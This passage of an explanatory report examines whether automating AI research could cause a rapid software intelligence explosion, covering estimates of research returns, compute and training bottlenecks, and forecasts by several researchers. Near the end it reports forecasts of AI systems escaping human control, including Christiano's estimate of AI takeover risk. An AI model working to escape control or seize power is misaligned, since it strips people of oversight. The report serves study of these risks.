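The measures of research effort leave out some relevant researchers. A count of language papers excludes computer vision research, which contributed a lot to the "residual connections" (shortcuts between the layers of a network) used in language models. OpenAI's staff numbers don't include academic researchers at all. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at AI companies, so adding it to the OpenAI figures would raise r. But Ho and Whitfill also argue that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the largest scale. Paper counts also exclude company researchers who don't publish. If their number grew faster than the number of papers, including them would lower r.

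Most estimates measure output only from the initial training on huge amounts of text, and leave out later improvements such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, although these models need more compute for each answer. Including such gains would raise the estimates of r.

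Training efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure. The number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how much compute a model needs to run, not how much it needed to train. The two are easy to confuse. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three estimates in which the compute required halves every six to eight months, and notes that two are for training and the third is for running a finished model. Chan and colleagues report that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. They add that nobody knows whether research into running efficiency has similar returns.

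Changing only the efficiency estimate can move r from well below 1 to well above it. The next table divides several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected by the same growth in effort, a tripling every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Initial training, largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
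| Initial training, all scales together | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

The calculation also assumes steady growth, which may have ended. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make the formula inaccurate until progress settles into a new steady pace.

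Even a correct value of r might not predict what happens after full automation, because the growth equation may fail when the research workforce suddenly becomes vastly larger. Ho and Whitfill argue that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They mention an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits what additional researchers can achieve at any moment. This model avoids the implication of unlimited progress in minutes, but it is harder to estimate from data.

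### Experiments instead of statistics

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now be more useful. They suggest measuring how much software progress comes from better training data, testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets to compare how much each improves the software. If researchers with little compute did almost as well as the rest, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle to an explosion. Ho and Whitfill concede that few organisations have enough compute to test methods at the largest scale, which would take as much as training a leading model.

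Nobody appears to have published the randomised experiment by late 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues listed a version of it, randomising both labour and compute, among the data they wanted from AI companies. They admitted that it would be expensive and suggested replacing some of the people with AI agents. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

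*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a small experiment on the role of data. Patel and Han took a public recipe for building language models and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over six years, far less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give. The combined gain works out to 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate of threefold. Patel and Han note that their models were too small to show many of the gains that depend on scale.

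It is unclear whether a large role for data makes an explosion more or less likely. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from better selection are limited. Ho and Whitfill say that such a result could make them think an explosion less likely. But Patel and Han report an argument from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could easily test different ways of selecting data, which might speed up this kind of progress a lot.

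METR (2026) measured the returns to research effort more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary tests, METR spent more than $10,000 on AI agents and estimated that people became better value than agents once the budget passed a threshold between zero and $3,000. The contest involves only one small model, so its results can't give a value of r for the whole field, but METR didn't have to use papers as a stand-in for effort.

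### What the intervals mean for duration

Two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals extend below 1, and at values below 1 there would be no explosion. A range of 0.7 to 2.1 gave Li and colleagues about a one-in-four chance of this outcome. One of the two intervals is almost identical to that range, and the other extends much further down.

The interval for language models is entirely above 1 but covers very different durations. At the bottom of the interval, which matches Tadepalli's 1.07, the growth equation breaks down after almost eight years. At the top, with the same β and first doubling, it breaks down in less than six months. A government that needed a year to carry out a halt might have ample time in the first case but would be too late in the second.

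The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the measures of effort and progress were accurate. The OpenAI figures give an r of 0.96 for language models, which is too low for an explosion and outside the interval estimated from the publication record for the same subfield.

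## Limits from computing power, training time and parallel work

The growth equations assume that a company can make full use of every AI researcher it adds. But experiments need chips, training a model takes months, and some research steps can't begin until others have finished. Some of these limits could prevent a software explosion, while others would only slow it down and give governments more time to react.

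### The compute bottleneck

Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea will improve an AI model without training models to test it, which takes compute. Extra researchers would help at first by designing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. But with a fixed stock of chips, an AI company would eventually get as much as it could from each experiment, and any further researchers would just wait for chips. Progress would then slow down, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers this the best objection to a software explosion, though he doesn't ultimately find it convincing.

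AIs that do research run on chips, so the company has to divide its chips between running them, testing their ideas and training the next model. Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run the AI researchers, so it doesn't address whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training would prevent an intelligence explosion.

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a "constant elasticity of substitution" production function:

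Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), and more labour always helps, but by less and less. If ρ is negative, adding labour alone cannot raise the pace of progress above a fixed limit.

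To find the ceiling, give both inputs equal weight (α = 0.5) and set today's compute, labour and pace to 1. Then keep compute at 1 and increase labour without limit. With ρ = −0.2, the term L^(−0.2) shrinks to nothing, which leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

An unlimited number of AI researchers, however capable, would therefore speed up progress by a factor of at most about 30. With ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or just under 6, and with ρ = −1 it is 2. The next table shows how the pace of progress approaches each ceiling.

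| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also changes the condition for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu worked out the conditions under which software quality would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. If ρ is above 0, the familiar condition r > 1 is enough. If ρ is exactly 0, r × (1−α) has to be above 1, so with equal weights r has to be above 2. If ρ is below 0, progress accelerates indefinitely only if β is also below 0, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

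### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They looked at how the amount of research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute falls by 1% and companies respond by using 2% more of it per employee, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 2. It is another way of expressing ρ:

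ρ = 1 − 1/σ

There is a ceiling when σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), but not when σ is above 1 (ρ is positive).

The baseline version uses raw compute as the input. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had increased compute per employee by even more. This gave a σ estimate of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.

Their other version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments. Training runs had grown so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute.

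The two versions differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If an experiment of the size companies ran in 2020 still shows what will work in today's largest models, falling compute prices let a company run many more useful experiments. But if a useful experiment has to use, for example, 1% as much compute as the largest training run, and that run grows as fast as compute gets cheaper, the company can't run any more useful experiments than before.

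Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that holding the ratio constant amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so their second estimate could be badly wrong. A constant ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, which makes the very close fit less impressive.

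The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are measured. With one alternative measure, it fell to 0.89. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, although a high one of about 300 times today's pace if the weights are equal. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across all their checks, which also included using different years and DeepMind alone.

If the σ estimate of 2.58 is right, the durations calculated from the growth equations still apply, including the 17 months to reach a tenfold pace. If the estimate close to zero is right, a million AI researchers with today's chips would achieve hardly more than the current staff. There would be no software explosion, and the pace of progress would depend on how quickly companies could get more chips.

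### Can AI researchers get around the bottleneck?

Epoch AI's version of the objection, quoted by Forethought, is that "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on experiments, so it looked at other parts of the economy. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, so the substitution parameter ρ is about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that with ρ that low, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

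Davidson gives several reasons not to apply figures like this to AI research. Studies of ρ typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The researchers' median guess was six times. These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't establish the right value.

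Davidson also notes that estimates of ρ tend to be closer to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested an extreme version in which they work through a neural network's calculations in their heads instead of running the experiment. Davidson agrees that this wouldn't be feasible, and it wouldn't save any compute either, because AI researchers themselves run on chips.

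He also replies that better software lets experiments use less computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This is true, but it doesn't help if experiments have to be close to the frontier. Chan and colleagues note that greater efficiency reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. A company that uses the computing power it saves to train a better model can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

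Davidson responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. But rapid growth in the number of researchers over the same period could have hidden a bottleneck. Much of the measured progress may also have depended on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

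Greenblatt makes a different historical argument. Over about 13 years, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into frontier research grew by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become almost worthless without more of the other. If ρ is −0.4 and compute and labour matter equally today, the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about 1%. It also implies that companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on compute as it gets cheaper, but they have been spending more and more.

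Davidson accepted this as strong evidence against a very negative ρ for raw compute. The evidence is much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has grown by far less than eight orders of magnitude. As its models grew, a company would also need to spend far more on compute just to run the same number of these experiments, which matches what companies have done.

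The most important remaining reply is that researchers might learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs, and that further research could improve these predictions. But they also say that small experiments may show little about what works at the frontier, and that settling the question will take more data. The transformer is an example of both possibilities. Small experiments would have shown its advantage over the LSTM, but would have understated that advantage unless researchers also measured how fast it grew with scale.

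Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, based mainly on the ceilings that different values would put on the speed-up. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, given how much they could improve experiments and every other part of the work. This judgement is informed but untested, and rests partly on conversations with AI researchers. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could increase by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

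The replies make a ceiling of two or six times today's pace unlikely if researchers can learn from small experiments, but they don't rule it out if useful experiments have to be close to the frontier. The dispute matters less for the early months than for the eventual outcome. In the table above, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress tenfold when ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold when ρ is 0, and governments would struggle to keep up with either.

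### Waiting for models to train

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for its training runs to finish. According to Chan and colleagues, a run can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because many of the calculations need the results of earlier ones.

More efficient training shortens the generation time only if the company uses the savings to finish sooner. A company in a race might well keep its training runs the same length and use the savings to get a better model.

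A company can also improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again, for instance by training it further on tasks with checkable answers or giving it better tools. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around long training runs but don't know how far it could go. Ord argues that such fast loops run out of gains unless the underlying model improves. If he is right, a company would still need full training runs from time to time.

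The forum post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) makes the strongest case that training time would slow an intelligence explosion. It predicts that AI systems will think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but learn slowly, gaining "deep skills" only when a new model is trained, which takes weeks to months. Most of that time is spent on computation, so automating the human work around it wouldn't shorten it much. Smaller models would train faster, but the post argues that they probably wouldn't be good enough to do the research.

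If nobody finds a better way for AI to learn, the loop gets faster only as companies add compute. The author expects growth in compute to slow after about 2028, and again from about 2032. Robots that build more robots and factories might then increase compute a thousandfold by 2044 to 2050, and the twenty-year figure is based on this timeline.

The author describes twenty years as an upper bound, not a prediction of how long governments have, and gives a 50% chance that a takeoff happens by 2032. At any time, someone could invent an AI system that learns efficiently as it works, and existing chips would then be enough for a software explosion. The author holds that the upper bound doesn't depend on how soon that happens, because by about 2045 to 2050 even slow-learning systems would have done centuries' worth of research. But the long wait before then assumes that the first automated researchers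 would have no great advantage over people in finding such a method, and it's hard to be confident of that when they think hundreds of times faster.

Even if training is slow, governments might still not have enough time to react. If each round of training took two months and dangerous abilities were three rounds away, those abilities would arrive in six months, however long AI took to become superhuman at everything else.

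Progress could be slower in fields that need evidence from the physical world. AI researchers can quickly test whether a change to their own software works, but Chan and colleagues note that in biology, AI systems may have to rely on slower and more expensive real-world feedback. That would delay some dangerous abilities without slowing AI research itself.

### How much research can happen at once

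Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some steps in research have to follow others, however many researchers are available. For this reason, Trammell, like Ho and Whitfill, rejects the assumption in the usual growth equations that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already billions of them.

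Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for coordinating them. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, which lets a single project use more compute at once.

The outcome depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth of the research workforce, the usual equations still apply. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Past estimates of r can't be used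 to tell which case applies, because the number of researchers has never grown fast enough to test them.

AI research is hard to divide up for two reasons. Experiments contain steps that have to happen in order, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once without making any single one much faster. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

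Repeated work is already a problem for small teams of AI agents. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents trying to improve libexpat, a program that reads XML files. When the agents had no individual assignments, three of them independently added the same feature, and none of the three versions improved the score. Later in the same run, two agents submitted code that was identical except for one label.

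AI agents can get better results when they are better coordinated. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares ways of organising agents that write kernels, the low-level programs that do calculations on chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced kernels that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared their experience but had no specialised roles. These gains came from small teams working on narrow problems, so they don't show whether a company could coordinate millions of agents.

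Unlike people, new copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge without years of training, and they can share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell expects this could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together productively. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. However, developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than people.

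Nobody has measured where the limit lies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and a fixed time to work on it, to see when extra agents stop helping. If the one-time jump is large, a company might go through the most dangerous months before reaching the limit.

### Why preventing an explosion may not buy much time

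Governments can have very little time to react even if a bottleneck stops progress from accelerating. Suppose full automation suddenly gives a company 1,000 times as much research labour, while its stock of chips stays fixed. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.72, values that would produce an explosion if compute were not a constraint. Before the jump, software quality doubles every 4.5 months. The table combines the growth equation with the production function, giving compute and labour equal weight.

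| Case | Pace on the first day | Time until software is 8 times as good | 64 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues | 1 | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| Jump in labour, ρ = −0.2 | 10 | 2.4 months | 10.4 months |
| Jump in labour, ρ = −0.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 months | 32 months |

In both cases with a jump, progress is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, so there is no explosion. Yet when ρ is −0.2, more than a year's worth of progress happens in about ten weeks. When ρ is −0.4, progress slows so quickly that a 64-fold improvement takes longer than at the old pace, which relied on a growing supply of chips and staff. The eightfold improvement still arrives more than seven months early.

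Training time, by contrast, adds a delay at the beginning, when a government needs it most, but doesn't stop software from improving. Suppose the company can't use any of the improvements until a three-month training run has built them into a new model. With ρ at −0.2, the original AI researchers need about three months to find enough improvements for an eightfold gain, and training takes another three, so the new model is ready after six months instead of 2.4. With ρ at −0.4, it takes 9.4 months instead of 6.1. The delay is shorter if the company can build some of the improvements into its existing model.

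If software eight times as good were dangerous, and a government noticed the jump on the first day but needed seven months to make a halt take effect, the ceiling on research speed alone would not give it enough time, whether ρ is −0.4 or −0.2. With the training delay added, the government would have enough time when ρ is −0.4 but would still be a month late when ρ is −0.2.

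## Forecasts of how long the acceleration would last

Several forecasters have combined growth equations with assumptions about compute, training and the limits of software. Some expect an explosion to take a few months, and others doubt that one will happen.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, forecast how much AI progress would follow the full automation of AI research, rather than when a particular ability would arrive. They assume that the stock of chips stays fixed. They define a year of progress as what the field achieved in a typical year between 2020 and 2024 from extra compute and better software together, and they attribute half of it to software. With chips fixed, all progress must come from software, so three years of progress within one year requires six years' worth of software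 improvement. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks.

The simulation moves from one doubling of software quality to the next:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The exponent p measures how much additional parallel labour speeds up research. At the central value of 0.3, twice as many researchers make progress 23% faster. The parameter r already includes a discount for the fixed supply of compute. r falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero when software can't get any better.

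At the central values (p = 0.3 and r = 1.2), each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before. With the exponents Chan and colleagues use, it takes 76% as long, mainly because they assume extra labour helps far more. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the acceleration also ends early. Once software has gone through a sixth of its possible doublings, r has dropped to 1 and progress begins to slow.

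Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. They assume that full automation would raise the pace of software progress to between 2 and 32 times its recent level, with a median of 8. The jump comes from the 900-fold increase in research labour that their strict definition of full automation implies. Five researchers who considered an increase of this size estimated, on average, a 5-fold speed-up in overall progress, which implies a 10-fold speed-up in software alone. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the software figure was 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI systems may already have made the easy improvements before full automation.

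The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives progress about a 60% chance of accelerating after the jump. The paper starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It raises this to about 4 because better software also makes systems more capable and the later stages of training bring further gains. It then lowers the figure to 1.2 because chips would no longer be growing in number and returns probably worsen as software improves. These corrections are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates. The correction for capability alone doubles r, and without it the same steps would end at about 0.6.

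They are least confident about how far software could improve after full automation before reaching its limits, which they estimate at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Part of this estimate comes from comparing the 10^28 calculations they assume it takes to train an automated researcher with the perhaps 10^24 in a human lifetime of learning. The rest comes from guesses about how far a learning system could surpass the brain. For example, they estimate a gain of 10-fold to 100,000-fold from training on far more data than a person could take in during a lifetime. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude corresponds to roughly a year of progress at that pace.

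At least three years of progress happen within one year in 57% of the simulations, and within four months in 41%. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. At least ten years of progress happen within one year in 18% of the simulations, and within four months in 12%. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and warn against trusting the exact numbers. They almost rule out thirty years of progress in one year, because it would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or a radically different kind of AI.

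The one-year results depend heavily on the range chosen for the initial jump. Six years of software improvement in one year requires a sixfold pace, and a number drawn from that range is above 6 about 60% of the time. It is above 20, the pace needed for ten years of progress, about 17% of the time. A simulation with no feedback, in which the pace jumped once and then stayed the same, would therefore give almost the same one-year figures. Feedback makes more difference over four months. At a constant pace, three years of progress would fit into four months in about 21% of cases, and ten years in none.

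Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their results depend heavily on guesswork and subjective judgement. They add that the simulation can overestimate the explosion because it starts abruptly at full automation, whereas earlier systems would already have used up some of the possible gains. A version with a gradual build-up led to the same broad conclusion, as did one in which each new generation of AI has to be trained from scratch, but neither version tests whether the input ranges are right.

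### *AI 2027* and its successor

The takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 relies much less on estimates of r. They estimated how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work at each stage. Suppose people alone would need five years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that can do all AI research. A constant fivefold speed-up would reduce that to one year, and a speed-up that started at fivefold and grew would reduce it further.

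This method makes the explosion fast because the speed-ups multiply. According to Davidson and Houlden, the *AI 2027* analysis gives a fivefold speed-up for the superhuman coder and a 417-fold speed-up for a superhuman AI researcher. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a roughly 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario.

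*Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), written by a member of the scenario's team, described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo's median for the explosion had already moved to 2028, and other team members had later dates.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about eighteen months instead of twelve. By July 2026, preliminary data had raised the figure to 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to about sixteen months. This simple rescaling doesn't test the forecast of the explosion itself, because the data come from before AI had taken over the research.

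In December 2025, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project replaced the original calculations with a single model of both the approach to automation and the takeoff. The new model forecasts an Automated Coder three to five years later than the previous model forecast full coding automation, largely because it has AI speeding up research less before that point.

In the new model, both the arrival of the Automated Coder and the time from then to superintelligence depend heavily on compute growth. With Kokotajlo's parameters, if companies keep adding compute, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 16 months later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031 and superintelligence takes another four years. If it stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder doesn't arrive until 2039, and the takeoff lasts well over five years.

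The model is so sensitive to compute because it treats experiments as a major limit on research. Ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the coding workforce by 100 only doubles research effort, and no amount of extra coding labour can raise it more than 15-fold. The 16-month forecast therefore assumes that data centres keep growing, so it can't be applied directly to a software-only explosion.

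Freezing compute years before AI automates coding also differs somewhat from a software explosion, in which the number of chips stops growing only around full automation. A later freeze would probably delay progress less, because a company would start with more chips and the lack of new ones would affect it only gradually. Lifland thought in January 2026 that the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out automated chip design and the automation of the wider economy, but neither applies to a software-only explosion.

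### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly. They used a new method to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, extrapolating from how quickly the gain in speed that AI gives software engineers at AI companies was doubling. The gain is the speed multiple minus one, so an engineer whom AI makes three times as fast has a gain of two.

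Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

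The update uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is close to full automation of AI research, though people might still contribute something. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

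All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The forecasters used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending a chart of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027. Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028, although people may overestimate this. These extrapolations leave out the further acceleration that automation would cause, which the project's full model includes. When the forecasters kept only simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up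 in November, the model's median fell to February 2027. Also requiring a match to a smaller speed-up in May made the result later, because the two figures together implied slower growth than most of those simulations had.

These dates imply a very short interval between automated research (the Superhuman AI Researcher) and an AI that is better than experts at nearly everything (TED-AI). If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived between July and September 2027, TED-AI would have to follow within about three to six months to arrive before 2028. If the researcher arrived in February, the interval could be as long as ten or eleven months. The forecasters treat the step between the two as more AI research, which the automated researchers would do very quickly.

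Tadepalli (2026) disputes this assumption in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that getting from a superhuman researcher to TED-AI may require data from fields outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. METR's findings concern AI research inside one company, so they are not evidence about this step. The 1.7-fold estimate could also be too high, because METR did not rule out unusually fast growth in Anthropic's compute for experiments. If that compute had grown to twice its trend level, a model by Ryan Greenblatt implies that capabilities would have progressed 1.24 times as fast even if AI's contribution had not increased.

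In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts the evidence for earlier automation but sees only moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards. METR's results convinced him that better AI adds much more research labour than he had thought, but only slightly changed his view of how much that labour can achieve when compute is limited. A company might well double its pace before a lack of compute stopped it from going several times faster. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

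Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The disagreement about the date is therefore fairly small, and there is more disagreement about what happens next.

### Christiano's forecast

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He defined superintelligence as AI systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of controlling them. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had joined OpenAI's board shortly before the interview, but he spoke as a private citizen.

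He counts the year from November 2026 rather than from full automation. In that third of cases, companies would have to finish automating AI research and then reach superintelligence within those twelve months, so the explosion itself would take only part of the year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that it is urgent to find out whether the world is "three months or six months or 12 months away" from AI that could overthrow a government. Christiano was describing possibilities he considered plausible, not giving a forecast range. But even 12 months would leave little time to set up a system for detecting an explosion, and Christiano doubts that existing risk assessment and governance would detect one in time.

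He put the risk of an AI takeover over the following year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. These are one person's judgements, and they imply that superintelligence within a year is less likely than not.

### Reasons to expect a slower explosion, or none

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, that is about one year of progress, while Davidson and Houlden consider 6 to 16 years possible. Epoch AI reached the same limit through a comparison with manufacturing.

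In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a software explosion within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's main reason is a lack of evidence that the loop could keep going for many orders of magnitude with the same chips and roughly the same real-world data.

Davidson replies that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without any faster growth in training compute. This counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. But it doesn't answer Erdil's doubts about later stages, when the extra labour would be hundreds of times greater, and the reply is weaker if compute for experiments grew unusually fast. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find ways for AI to learn from much less data, which would remove one of the limits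 that Erdil describes. That is plausible, but it assumes that progress will already have accelerated a lot.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. If he is right, even fully automated research would not set off an explosion.

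The historical estimates of r suggest a much stronger loop than Naam's, since most are close to or above the threshold. Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, before METR published its estimate for Anthropic in November. A doubling of the pace isn't runaway acceleration, but it makes a loop as weak as Naam's harder to defend unless something other than AI caused most of the increase. Naam admits that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

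In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord argued that automating coding would leave research that AI systems had not yet shown they could do, such as spotting important conceptual problems or inventing new architectures. Even if they learned to do this, progress might level off as problems became more complex or software approached fundamental limits. His median date for AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science was 2038, with an 80% range from about three years away to more than a century away.

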